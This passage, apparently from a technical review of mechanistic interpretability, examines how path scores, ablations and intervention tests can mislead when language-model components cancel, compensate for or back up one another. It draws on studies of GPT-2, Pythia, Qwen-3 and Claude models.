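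Attribution graphs avoid this error when they link features, because each edge uses the dot product between what one feature writes and what the next one reads. An arrow between whole attention heads doesn't show whether the part of the first head's output that changed is the part that matters later.

Even when A affects C only through a single number B, the chain rule covers only small changes. Suppose B = A and C = (B − 1)², and A is 2. The derivatives are 1 and 2, so a small change in A changes C. But setting A to 0 leaves C at 1, its original value. If each function is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, any change in A changes C. ReLUs don't meet this condition because they are flat below zero.

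In a real network, it is hard to find a mediator that is a single number and that the whole effect must pass through. A feature's activation is a single number, but the effect can bypass it by many routes through the residual stream. Treating the full residual stream as the mediator removes those routes, but the mediator is then a vector with many dimensions.

### Is cancellation a coincidence?

Someone might accept these examples and still think that offsetting paths are too rare to worry about, because two paths cancel only if their strengths match exactly, which is very unlikely.

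Researchers in causal discovery, who try to infer causal graphs from data, often rely on this thought. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, explain that such methods usually assume "faithfulness", which means that causally linked variables are also statistically dependent. Their example is a linear system in which X₁ affects X₃ directly with strength p, and also through X₂ with strengths q and r. The covariance of X₁ and X₃ is then

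p + qr

when X₁ has a variance of 1. Faithfulness fails if this sum is zero. The combinations of p, q and r that make it exactly zero form a surface with no volume, so strengths drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of landing on it. A related assumption for experiments requires that intervening on a variable changes everything downstream of it, which would license the inference from a path to a difference.

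However, the strengths need not be random. Mazaheri and colleagues point out that cancellation occurs by design in engineered and evolved systems. For example, if gene A directly affects gene C, gene B may compensate when A's activity drops, keeping the level of C steady. They consider such cancellations very likely in practice because control systems are built to keep things stable.

They don't discuss trained networks, but training could have a similar effect, because it rewards the right output regardless of how the network computes it. If an early component helps on some prompts and adds an unwanted signal on others, training can lower the loss by adjusting a later component to remove that signal. The cancellation described in earlier sections is consistent with this, including the case of the Pythia-12B neurons whose direct effects were far larger than their total effects.

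Near-cancellation can also mislead researchers, and it can arise by chance. If p, q and r are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, p + qr will be within 0.1 of zero about 10 per cent of the time. In some of these cases both paths are weak, but in others two strong paths nearly cancel. Mazaheri and colleagues cite a 2013 result that near-cancellation can fill a large part of the space of possible strengths, because the surfaces of exact cancellation wind through the space and pass close to much of it.

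In causal discovery, near-cancellation causes trouble because researchers can't distinguish a weak dependence from none in a small sample. A researcher who reruns a network on one prompt has no sampling error and can measure even a tiny total effect. The danger is that they assume two strong links must produce a large total effect, and don't measure it.

The coincidence objection also applies only to offsetting paths. The dog bite involves no cancellation, and neither does the residual stream example.

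Mazaheri and colleagues propose a weaker assumption that allows for cancellation. Intervening on a variable must change a direct effect if no other path leads from the variable to that effect. In the gene example, changing A must change B, but it need not change C.

### What a circuit loses by keeping only parts that affect the output

One response to these problems would be to keep only the parts whose removal changes the output, so that every remaining part makes a difference on its own. Mueller uses Pythia 70M, a small language model, to show what this can leave out.

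Earlier work by Marks and colleagues traced how the model continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Their circuit combined a mechanism that copies elements from earlier in the text with a succession mechanism that promotes the next item in a sequence. The succession mechanism appeared at an attention feature in layer 3 with no incoming edges, so the diagram did not show how the model computes this feature, which represents "next in the sequence".

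Mueller then repeated the search, this time looking for features that affect the activation of the succession feature rather than the model's prediction. The search used gradients to estimate the effect of setting each of nearly 600,000 features to zero, and kept the features whose estimated effect was above a threshold.

The new circuit contains features and edges missing from the original. In one chain, layer 0 features that detect particular numbers feed layer 1 features that detect sequences of numbers in any order, which feed layer 2 features that detect increasing sequences. Another chain starts with features for all commas, narrows to commas in lists of numbers, and then covers both the commas and the items in such lists. Judging by the new circuit, the succession feature also seems to respond mainly to numbers, although the original work described a more general mechanism for ordered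 lists.

This is one example, and Mueller labeled the features by hand and estimated their effects from gradients. It is still good evidence that a search aimed at the output can miss how an important intermediate feature arises. The edges support claims about the succession feature, not about the model's final prediction. Removing a number detector might weaken the succession feature without changing the predicted "4", for instance if the copying mechanism were enough to produce it.

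Keeping every local dependence would make a circuit unreadable. Mueller also found features for citations with a number in square brackets, which may only reflect how often such citations appeared in the dataset. He recommends using more varied data, so that features tied to one kind of text are less likely to pass the threshold, and testing the resulting circuit on text that differs from that data in controlled ways. How much to keep depends on the purpose. For editing or pruning a model, the parts that change the output may be enough, but predicting how the model will generalise also requires some of the parts that explain how those parts arise.

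## Redundant and compensating components

Removing a component that contributes to the output may change little if another component supplies the same thing. A high path score and a near-zero ablation effect can then both be accurate.

Philosophers distinguish two such cases. Mueller illustrates them with an example from Hall in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either would have broken the bottle alone, the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would otherwise have broken the bottle. The assassin's supervisor in the last section was also a preempted backup.

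### An OR gate and a backup switch

Suppose the output is 1 if A or B is 1. In an OR gate, the prompt switches on both A and B. In a backup switch, B reads A and comes on only if A is off. Each cell in the table gives the values of A and B, then the output.

| Intervention | OR gate | Backup switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Remove A | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Remove B | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 |
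| Remove A, hold B at its original value | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Remove both | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In both circuits, neither component seems to matter when they are removed one at a time, but removing both shows that the output depends on having at least one of them.

Removing A while holding B fixed measures A's path-specific effect along its direct edge to the output. In the backup switch, the output falls to 0 because B can't turn on to replace A. In the OR gate, it stays at 1 because B was already on. Path patching can therefore detect a cause that has a backup, but when two causes act simultaneously, it misses both. To find them, a researcher has to measure A's effect with B off, even though B was on in the actual run. Shapley-based scores include the case where B is off in their average.

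### Mueller's argument about missed causes

Mueller argues that redundancy is common in neural networks, so methods that intervene on one component at a time will systematically miss causes. The neurons in an MLP layer all write to the residual stream at once, and some probably have similar effects. Researchers can also prune a model, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance, which suggests that parts of the original model are redundant.

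Redundancy can be less exact than in an OR gate. In one of his examples, two neurons each raise the activation of a third, whose output levels off. Suppose the third neuron follows the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and each of the first two adds 4 to x. With both active, the output is 0.9997. Removing one lowers it to 0.982, a drop of less than 0.02, but removing both lowers it to 0.5. The joint effect is about 14 times the sum of the separate effects.

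Redundancy can also depend on the prompts. A neuron for geographical terms and one for political terms might both help a model name a country. On a narrow set of questions they would always be active together, and only more varied questions would activate one without the other.

Mueller argues that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, accepting a few missed causes to keep the search manageable would bias which features are found, and a whole class of them could stay hidden.

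He suggests removing the components already found and checking whether new ones start to matter. This works for backup components, but for simultaneous causes there is no obvious place to start, so researchers may have to search over sets of components. He also recommends switching components on where they are normally off, which finds both inputs to an OR gate, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example.

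His claim that simple ablation would find a preempting cause and miss only its backup is too optimistic. In the table, removing A alone changes nothing, so simple ablation misses both A and its backup. It finds A only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss.

The evidence for simultaneous overdetermination in large language models is weaker than the evidence for backups. Mueller also concedes that nobody had demonstrated it as of 2024. When several components push the output the same way, their effects usually add up, so each component's contribution can be measured. Some later findings come closer to overdetermination. For example, Edin and colleagues found cases where attention is split between positions with the same content, and Oskin found separate sets of components that can each produce the same prediction.

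### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

On the names task, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three mover heads with their averages over the corrupted prompts. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, although they had expected the circuit to fail. They then repeated path patching on the altered model and selected the eight heads that now had the largest direct effects.

Before the intervention, four of these backup heads already behaved much like mover heads. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the last two favoured the repeated name. Wang and colleagues suggest that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but they didn't test this.

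Path patching had detected the mover heads because it holds the other heads fixed, as in the fourth row of the table.

To look for further redundancy, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads K from their circuit C and from the full model M, and compared the results:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits joined by an OR gate and a researcher has found only one. Removing everything in that circuit leaves the researcher's version with nothing, while the full model still works. The gaps were small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's normal logit difference. The circuit of 26 heads was therefore still missing parts that matter once others are gone.

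Similarly, the model still did well after losing any single MLP except the first, but it couldn't do the task after losing all the later ones together. This doesn't prove that the MLPs are redundant, because many small separate effects could also add up to failure.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) start from the same heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three mover heads changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from a baseline of 2.57. Removing the movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

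They prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can always identify a backup. B in the backup switch shows why. While A is on, all three quantities are 0 for B, just as they would be for a component with no connection to the output. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect twice:

score of u = (size of u's effect with the main heads removed) − (size of u's effect in the intact model)

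A head that has the same effect in both conditions scores 0, even if that effect is large. The difference between the two effects contains every interaction between u and the removed heads, including interactions with several of them at once.

This method scored 0.941 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every known backup ranks above every other head. Ordinary single ablation scored 0.603, and the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Gong and colleagues also removed 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage to the model's output. The average score was then only 0.40, so the method does not simply pick out heads that respond to any damage.

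The ranking is still imperfect. Only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, and the method's average precision, which depends more on the top of the list, was 0.557. On eight other models, adding the heads the method selected improved incomplete circuits more than adding the same number of random heads.

### Switches and counterweights

A backup need not switch on when the main component fails. It can respond to that component all the time, in proportion to its signal. For example, let

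B = 4 − 0.75A

Y = A + B

and let A be 4.

| Intervention | B | Output Y | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Remove A | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Remove A, hold B at 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Remove B | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 5 |

B makes up for three quarters of the loss of A, and removing both does 2.5 times the combined damage of removing each alone. The network is linear and has no switch that turns B on when A is removed, even though both results resemble the effects of a backup component.

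Here the signed path sum from A to Y is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and multiplying it by A's activation correctly predicts a drop of 1. In the backup switch, activation times gradient also predicts a drop of 1 when A is removed, but the output doesn't change. Signed path sums can therefore account for proportional compensation but may miss compensation that begins only past a threshold.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that real self-repair is of the proportional kind. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the core's signal in steps and measured how much each of 81 later units supported the verdict:

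support = own contribution + γ × core signal

A unit with a negative γ is a "counterweight" because it supports the verdict more as the core's signal weakens. A switch's support would stay constant until the signal fell to some threshold, and then rise.

The responses were close to linear. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model (1 is a perfect prediction). For 68 of the 81 units, γ was reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The size of γ also correlated with how closely the unit's input weights matched the core's output, so researchers may be able to look for likely compensators before removing anything.

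Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads on the names task in GPT-2 small. Seven of them followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that many backup heads were already copying names.

The study is good evidence that much compensation exists before anyone intervenes, but it doesn't rule out switches. Its main experiments cover one kind of question, and Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights relate to words for truth or falsehood. The responses are also linear only within the normal range of the core's activations and level off beyond it. Removing a component often takes a network outside that range.

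### How much of the loss other components restore

Ahmad and colleagues also summarise earlier work on self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported compensation between layers of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and called it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. They attributed part of it to normalisation and part to a small number of MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed.

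Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate these influences on the names task. They remove the heads that copy the right name and split the result exactly:

fall in output = direct contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − effect of final normalisation

Some heads lower the logit of whichever name the model is about to predict. When that prediction weakens, they subtract less, which is released suppression. The backup response is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLPs. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest copying heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from released suppression, 0.51 from the backup response, and the remaining 0.14 or so from normalisation.

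They then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data. The table shows results for the smallest and largest models in cases where the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by the rest of the model | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Fall in the logit difference | about −0.05 | about 0.38 |

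A path score restricted to direct edges would be 0.5 in both models, because the heads' direct contribution was the same. In the small model, that contribution made no positive difference, and removing the heads slightly improved the logit difference. In the large model, about three quarters of the direct contribution reached the output.

Much of the gap comes from the suppressing heads, which normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the small model, compared with 0.2 in the large one, so the small model can regain more when they suppress less. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models first overshoot the answer and then correct it. In the four smaller models, the preference for the right name did rise above its final level in the middle layers before falling, but this is only a correlation.

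Another family of models showed a similar trend. If the trend continues, direct contributions may be a better guide to total effects in larger models. However, the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters, and the result covers one narrow task.

### Normalisation and unnatural states

Some apparent repair may occur without any component changing its output, because removing a head also changes the scale that the final normalisation step divides by. If the scale falls from 10 to 8, every remaining contribution grows by a quarter, so components that supplied 2 logits now supply 2.5.

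In GPT-2 XL, the effect of normalisation was never more than 0.21 logits, and it slightly increased the damage once Gupta and colleagues had removed more than about 140 heads. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked. That figure may be too low for ordinary ablation, because they replaced the core's signal with its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as removing the signal does. Gong and colleagues found that backup heads were easier to detect when normalisation was held fixed, so normalisation doesn't account for those heads either.

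A bigger concern is that ablation can create activations that the network never normally has. Ahmad and colleagues express any replacement value v as a dose:

dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where a is the component's activation on the prompt, a′ is its activation on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and m is the midpoint between them. A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. Setting it to 5 removes the signal. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −5 on the true statement, five times a full reversal. On the false statement, the dose is +5, so the ablation exaggerates the signal instead of removing it.

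Averaging over a dataset avoids most of this bias overall, but the bias can still be large on a prompt where the two activations are close together. Studies that use different ablations may therefore report different amounts of repair from the same mechanism.

Compensation also occurs when a component is damaged but not deleted. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten copying heads in Pythia-410M with only 4 bits of precision, which left the heads active but less accurate. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. The researchers deliberately chose poor settings for this test, so it doesn't show how much compensation to expect in ordinary use.

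### Does a compensated component make a difference?

There are two ways to interpret these measurements. If removing the mover heads lowers the logit difference by 5 per cent, then by the standard of counterfactual dependence they make little difference on these prompts. On the other view, the heads are important causes because they copied the right name into the output, and removing them has little effect only because other heads compensate. Mueller takes the second view of redundant causes in general, and treats the failure to find them as a fault in the test.

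The first answer, the total effect, is the useful one for predicting what an edit will do, because the rest of the network can respond after someone compresses or deletes a component. In the example of the compressed heads, looking only at direct contributions would overestimate the damage about threefold. Someone relying on them would also wrongly expect that removing three heads is enough to stop GPT-2 small from completing these sentences.

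However, a total effect predicts the result of only the edit that produced it. Once the mover heads are removed, the backup heads matter far more than before, so predicting the result of a second edit requires a new measurement. Predicting the result of removing several components at once also requires one.

To describe how the network produced its answer, it makes more sense to hold backups at their original values. In the backup switch, this credits A and not B, which is right because B was off. Joint ablation is less suitable because it shows that the output needs A or B but doesn't show which one produced it.

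Holding B at its original value doesn't reveal A's role in an OR gate, because the case for calling A a cause rests on what would happen if B were off. But if researchers may remove any other components first, they can make a very minor component look necessary. Wang and colleagues count a head as part of their circuit if removing it matters after they have removed some set of other heads. Every head passed, but for some the effect was only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference. Testing every subset is also impractical, since a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them.

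The disagreement is therefore mostly about which question to ask. A claim that a component "matters" is incomplete unless the researcher states whether the backup components could respond, were held fixed or were removed.

### Skill paths

In *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) propose treating whole paths as the unit of analysis and look for those that carry a general skill, such as repeating a pattern from earlier in the text. They claim to avoid preemption by intervening on all paths simultaneously. In the published version, *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) add that path patching cannot avoid the problem. But their example of preemption, in which Suzy and Billy throw at the same time, is a case of overdetermination. Path patching works for true preemption if it holds the backup fixed.

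The method has three steps. The first splits each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 pieces whose outputs add up exactly to the layer's output. MLPs are non-linear, so this requires a compensation term:

MLP(a + x) = MLP(a) + MLP(x) + compensation

where a is the attention output and x is the layer's input. The second step prunes the resulting graph. The third repeats the pruning on altered versions of each text that lack the skill. A path's score is the share of samples in which it survives pruning on the original text but on neither of the altered ones. The score therefore measures how often a path appears, not how much the output changes without it.

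Redundancy causes problems during pruning, before the third step begins. The 2024 version tests edges one at a time and deletes each one whose removal leaves the top prediction unchanged. In an OR gate, it would delete the first edge it tried and keep the second, because the output would then depend on the second. The published version normally uses a different greedy search. Comparing the surviving paths together can't recover a redundant path that pruning has deleted. Chen and colleagues report that different orders of their preferred search gave nearly the same graph, so cases where the order decides which edge survives may be rare in GPT-2 small, but they didn't test for redundancy directly.

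The compensation term raises another difficulty. If a and x are both 1 and the MLP computes OR, the two separate outputs are both 1 and the compensation is −1. This third term contains all of the redundancy, and Chen and colleagues always keep it in the graph. Recomputing the term after removing one path leaves the output at 1, so the path still looks unnecessary. Holding the term at −1 makes the output fall to 0, although the original network would still output 1.

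In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues removed all the paths for a skill, between 325 and 622 of them. The model then gave its original answer on 0 to 8 per cent of samples, compared with 18 to 30 per cent when they removed 500 random paths, so the selected paths matter more as a group than random ones. But they removed the selected paths from the pruned graph, where many possible substitutes were already missing, so the paths could be necessary there and still be replaceable in the full model.

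The most direct test was the names task, where the backup heads were already known, and the method didn't find them. Chen and colleagues suggest that their path-level analysis avoided preemption, but a method that misses preempted causes would give the same result. If the backups had been inactive in the intact model, a description of it could reasonably leave them out, but Wang and colleagues found several of them already copying names there.

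## Testing a claimed chain by intervention

Suppose an attribution graph suggests that feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises the output. A large path score doesn't establish that A raises the output through B and C, because the output may not depend on A even if each link holds, and other components may compensate. A researcher can test the claim on the original network by changing A and controlling what happens to B and C.

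### Holding the middle of the chain fixed

Suppose that on a given prompt A is 1, B is 3 and the output is 6. Three interventions show how much of A's effect passes through B:

1. Remove A and let everything downstream respond. B falls to 1 and the output falls to 2, so the total effect is 4.
2. Remove A but hold B at 3. The output falls only to 5, so an effect of 1 remains.
3. Leave A in place and set B to 1, the value it took when A was removed.

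Holding B fixed reduces the effect from 4 to 1. The difference of 3 is the effect of lowering B after A has been removed. Lowering B while A is still present may have a larger or smaller effect, so the last intervention is needed too. The table shows three networks that have the same results for the first two interventions but different results for the third.

| A | B | Output if the effects add | Output if A can stand in for B | Output if A needs B |
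|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

If the effects add, lowering B alone also reduces the output by 3, and the researcher can attribute 3 to B without qualification. If A can compensate for B, lowering B alone changes nothing, so B has an effect of 3 only when A is missing. If A's effect depends on B, lowering B alone reduces the output by the full 4, and removing A afterwards reduces it no further. In the last two networks, dividing the total between B and A's other routes would hide the interaction between them.

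The third intervention sets B to 1 rather than 0 because A supplies only part of B's activation. In the additive network, each unit of B adds 1.5 to the output, so setting B to 0 would lower the output by 4.5, more than A's whole effect.

The drop of 3 includes the effects of every route from B to the output. To measure how much goes through C, the researcher can set B to 1 while holding C at its original value. If the output then falls by 0.5 instead of 3, C accounts for the other 2.5, subject to the same check for interactions.

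Holding B fixed can also understate B's role. If another feature carries nearly the same signal, that feature's activation will still fall when A is removed, so A's effect will hardly shrink. The researcher then needs to hold both features fixed, just as redundant components have to be ablated together to reveal their effect.

Finally, the researcher should repeat the interventions on random features matched for number, layer and size of activation. If changing them lowers the output as much as changing B does, the result may only show that the network is sensitive to disturbances of that size.

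### A neuron that carries most of an effect

Oskin ran a version of this test on single MLP neurons in his GPT-2-sized model. One neuron, in layer 10, promotes the token "around". He added a vector to the residual stream at layer 8, in the direction that this neuron responds to most strongly. This raised the neuron's activation by 24.1 standard deviations and moved "around" from rank 1,116 to rank 32 among possible next tokens.

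He then zeroed the neuron's output and added the same vector. This time "around" moved only from rank 981 to rank 869. The share of the effect that passed through the neuron was therefore

1 − (981 − 869) / (1116 − 32) ≈ 0.90

The figure across twelve neurons was 0.86. Each run needs its own starting rank because zeroing the neuron had already moved the token "around" from rank 1,116 to 981. As a control, Oskin added a random direction, which changed neither the neuron's activation nor the token's rank.

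Zeroing the neuron differs slightly from holding it at its original value, because zeroing also removes the neuron's normal contribution. The two methods agree if that contribution simply adds to the rest. The exact share also depends on the scale, because ranks are not proportional to logits. The same example gives 0.97 if we compare the logarithms of the ranks.

More importantly, Oskin selected neurons that clearly promote a single token and designed the vectors that drove them from the neurons' own weights. When he estimated the direction from activations instead, the share fell to 0.55. The experiment is good evidence that an effect can travel almost entirely through one neuron, but it doesn't show that a model's own signals usually do.

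### Changing a feature that writes to several layers

Cross-layer transcoder features are harder to change cleanly. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the MLP output in layer 2, and the MLP in layer 3 responds by adding another 1. The transcoder may represent both as direct outputs of the feature. If a researcher subtracts 1 at layer 2 during an ordinary run, the MLP in layer 3 no longer adds its 1. Subtracting the feature's output at layer 3 as well would remove that effect twice.

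Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with "constrained patching". They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what each MLP in that range should output with the feature changed, and fix the outputs at those values. The MLPs in the range can't respond to the change, but the model recomputes everything after the range.

Iterative patching recomputes features inside the range as well, so it includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks. But it repeatedly converts activations into features and back, so errors can build up, and it is less suitable for checking a particular arrow.

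Because constrained patching clamps the MLPs, it can also serve as a rough test of mediation. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", the features for "Analytics" act mainly through features such as "say DA" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. Suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore have a large effect if the range ends before layer 13, and a smaller effect if the range extends over the later layers, because that holds the "say" features fixed. Ameisen and colleagues use this pattern to find the layers in which a feature has most of its effect.

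### Why the later links matter most

With attention frozen, an experiment will almost always confirm a direct edge from A to B, and is guaranteed to do so if the patched range ends at the layer where B reads its input. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the effects on C and the output as the real test of the graph.

Tests of single links can give nearly perfect results. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes 36,000 interventions on graphs of conversations. For each of the 40 strongest edges in a graph, the researchers added a small vector for the source feature and measured the change in the target's input. The direction of the change matched the edge's sign about 100 per cent of the time, and at least 95 per cent in every graph. These results support the individual edges, but they don't test any chain built from those edges, because the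 researchers measured effects only one link away from the source.

Ameisen and colleagues followed effects further in an experiment on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In the graph, one route computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate features for that pair, which activate a feature for sums ending in 5. A second route computes an approximate sum, around 92. Together, the two routes activate a feature for sums ending in 95.

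The researchers set each group of features to the negative of its original activation. Reversing the "ends in 6" features suppressed the whole last-digit route but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. Reversing the features behind the rough estimate did the opposite. This selective effect is good evidence for two separate routes, and that evidence covers links well beyond the first.

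The wrong answers are harder to interpret, and Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into their patterns. With the "ends in 6" features reversed, the model answered 98. The tens digit was right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, so the model seemed to have used the 9 twice. By the same reasoning, reversing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

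The experiment also doesn't show how much of the change passed through the features for the pair of digits. To measure that, researchers would have to reverse the "ends in 6" features again while holding the pair features at their original values.

Interventions can also check a missing arrow. In a graph for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the features for Michael Jordan and those for sport reach "basketball" by parallel routes. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" but a smaller effect on the other group, as expected from the graph.

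### Where the replacement model goes wrong

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so the accuracy of its predictions about the original model depends on how closely the two models' responses to a change match. When Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 but a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

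If the error is measured relative to the squared size of the change in the original model, a cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Most of the error at that point therefore comes from the direction of the predicted change rather than its size.

Errors compounded over later layers. The predicted changes gradually became less accurate in direction, and their size could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalisation is responsible, since it can't rescale the residual stream after a change. Ordinary transcoders had similar problems with direction, but their errors were smaller one layer after the change and grew slightly faster from there.

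For a chain that spans many layers, then, a graph predicts the sign of an effect more reliably than its size. The correlation of 0.72 between influence and ablation effects doesn't contradict this, because it compares only how the effects rank. If a graph predicts that removing A will lower the output by 4, the researcher still has to remove A from the original model to find out whether the output drops by 4 or by 1.

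### How the test can favour the hypothesis

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is coarse. They usually change several features at once and check only whether the effects go in the expected direction. Three other choices also make a graph easier to confirm.

The researchers often multiply a feature's activation by a negative number instead of setting it to 0. A factor of −1 changes the activation by twice its original value, and a factor of −5 changes it by six times that value. In the acronym example, suppressing the "say A" feature with a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, but a factor of −5 had a visible one. The researchers suspect that such strong changes are necessary because each feature captures only part of a mechanism. That may be right, but a result at −5 doesn't show that the answer depended on the feature being active. Setting the feature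 to 0 tests that directly.

For each group of features, they also choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. The largest of many measurements tends to overstate the typical one. A comparison with a random group of features is fair only if the researcher also chooses the range that gives the largest effect for that group.

They also freeze attention, which holds many possible mediators fixed. The measured effect may be smaller than the total effect, or larger if the change in attention would have compensated for the loss of A.

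### Planning for the next word

The 2026 study *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, includes several tests of feature chains in the open Qwen-3 models. One prompt ends with "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because "accountant" comes after it. In the graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activate "say an" features, which raise the logit for "an".

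Zeroing the planning features made "an" less likely on prompts a model had completed correctly, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely on prompts it had got wrong. Neither change did much when the right word was "a", the more common article. Zeroing an equal number of random active features occasionally did some harm, but boosting random features didn't help.

The researchers then repeated the changes with all other features frozen. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the planning features now did harm as often as it helped. Much of the original effect must therefore pass through other features. This fits the proposed chain, but freezing every other feature blocks all the indirect routes at once. Freezing only the "say an" features would show how much of the effect passes through them.

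From the graph's scores alone, the planning features would have looked fairly unimportant, because only a small proportion of the total influence flowed through them even when a model correctly predicted "an". Hanna and Ameisen think that much of the rest flows through features that promote articles in general, without favouring "a" or "an". Such features can strongly influence both logits without determining which is higher.

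### Two tests on rhyming couplets

The same study describes a chain that runs through attention. When a Qwen-3 model writes the second line of a couplet, certain features become active near the end of the line. These features seem to make attention heads attend to the end of the first line, where the heads pick up the sound that the next word has to match.

To test this, Hanna and Ameisen set the "near the end of a line" features to −5 times their usual activation. They used only couplets that the models had originally rhymed. Accuracy fell below 20 per cent in every model except the smallest.

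The researchers then changed only the proposed mediator. They found the five heads whose attention to the first line fell most when they suppressed the features, and redirected that attention without changing the features. Accuracy was 20 to 30 per cent higher than when they suppressed the features, but still far below the original 100 per cent. Redirecting the attention of five heads therefore reproduced much of the damage. This is good evidence for the middle link, which an experiment with frozen attention could not have found.

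In another experiment, an apparent mediator contributed very little. The researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line so that they represented a different sound. In the larger models, this changed both the final rhyme and the words leading up to it, so the model might seem to have chosen those words to prepare for the new rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by removing the last word and asking the model to supply it, with the rhyme features still changed. Changing those features had also changed the intermediate words, so they gave the model either the new intermediate words or the original ones. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, which means that restoring the original words didn't reduce the effect on the rhyme.

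### Swapping one fact for another

Birardi and Paulo (2026) report a larger set of interventions in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They studied prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in the language model Gemma-2-2B. The expected chain leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Their method groups features by how they respond to related prompts, so one group might represent Texas and another promote the word "Austin".

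To test the groups, they suppressed the features for one city, state or capital, amplified the corresponding features for another, and checked whether the model gave the second capital. They ran 44,596 interventions across four kinds of question and let attention change in response. For state capitals, the swap worked on 72.8 per cent of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7 per cent for random features matched in number and layer. Success rates for the other kinds of question ranged from 18.9 to 77.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 7.6 per cent for random features.

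They also compared their groups with features chosen only for high influence scores. In a test with 49 states as starting points and Texas as the target, their groups produced "Austin" 40 times. Groups labelled by people produced it 38 times, high-influence features at most 6 times, and random features never. Influence alone was therefore a poor guide to which features would produce a particular new answer, though changing high-influence features may still have disrupted the original one.

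For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups and searched for an effective strength, starting from a factor of 20. They ran the same kind of search for the random and high-influence features, so the search doesn't explain the gap. Strong amplification shows what the features can make the model do, but it doesn't show what the model would have done without them.

These swaps are also weaker evidence about the chain than about the groups. A successful swap often required changing only one or two of the three concepts, but that doesn't show how the concepts are linked. To test whether Dallas leads to Austin through Texas, a researcher would have to change the Dallas features while holding the Texas features fixed.

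### How the comparison changes the verdict

Even a carefully designed chain test depends on what replaces the original activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation:

- the size of the units, such as heads or features
- whether to change nodes, edges or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
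- whether to remove a signal from a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

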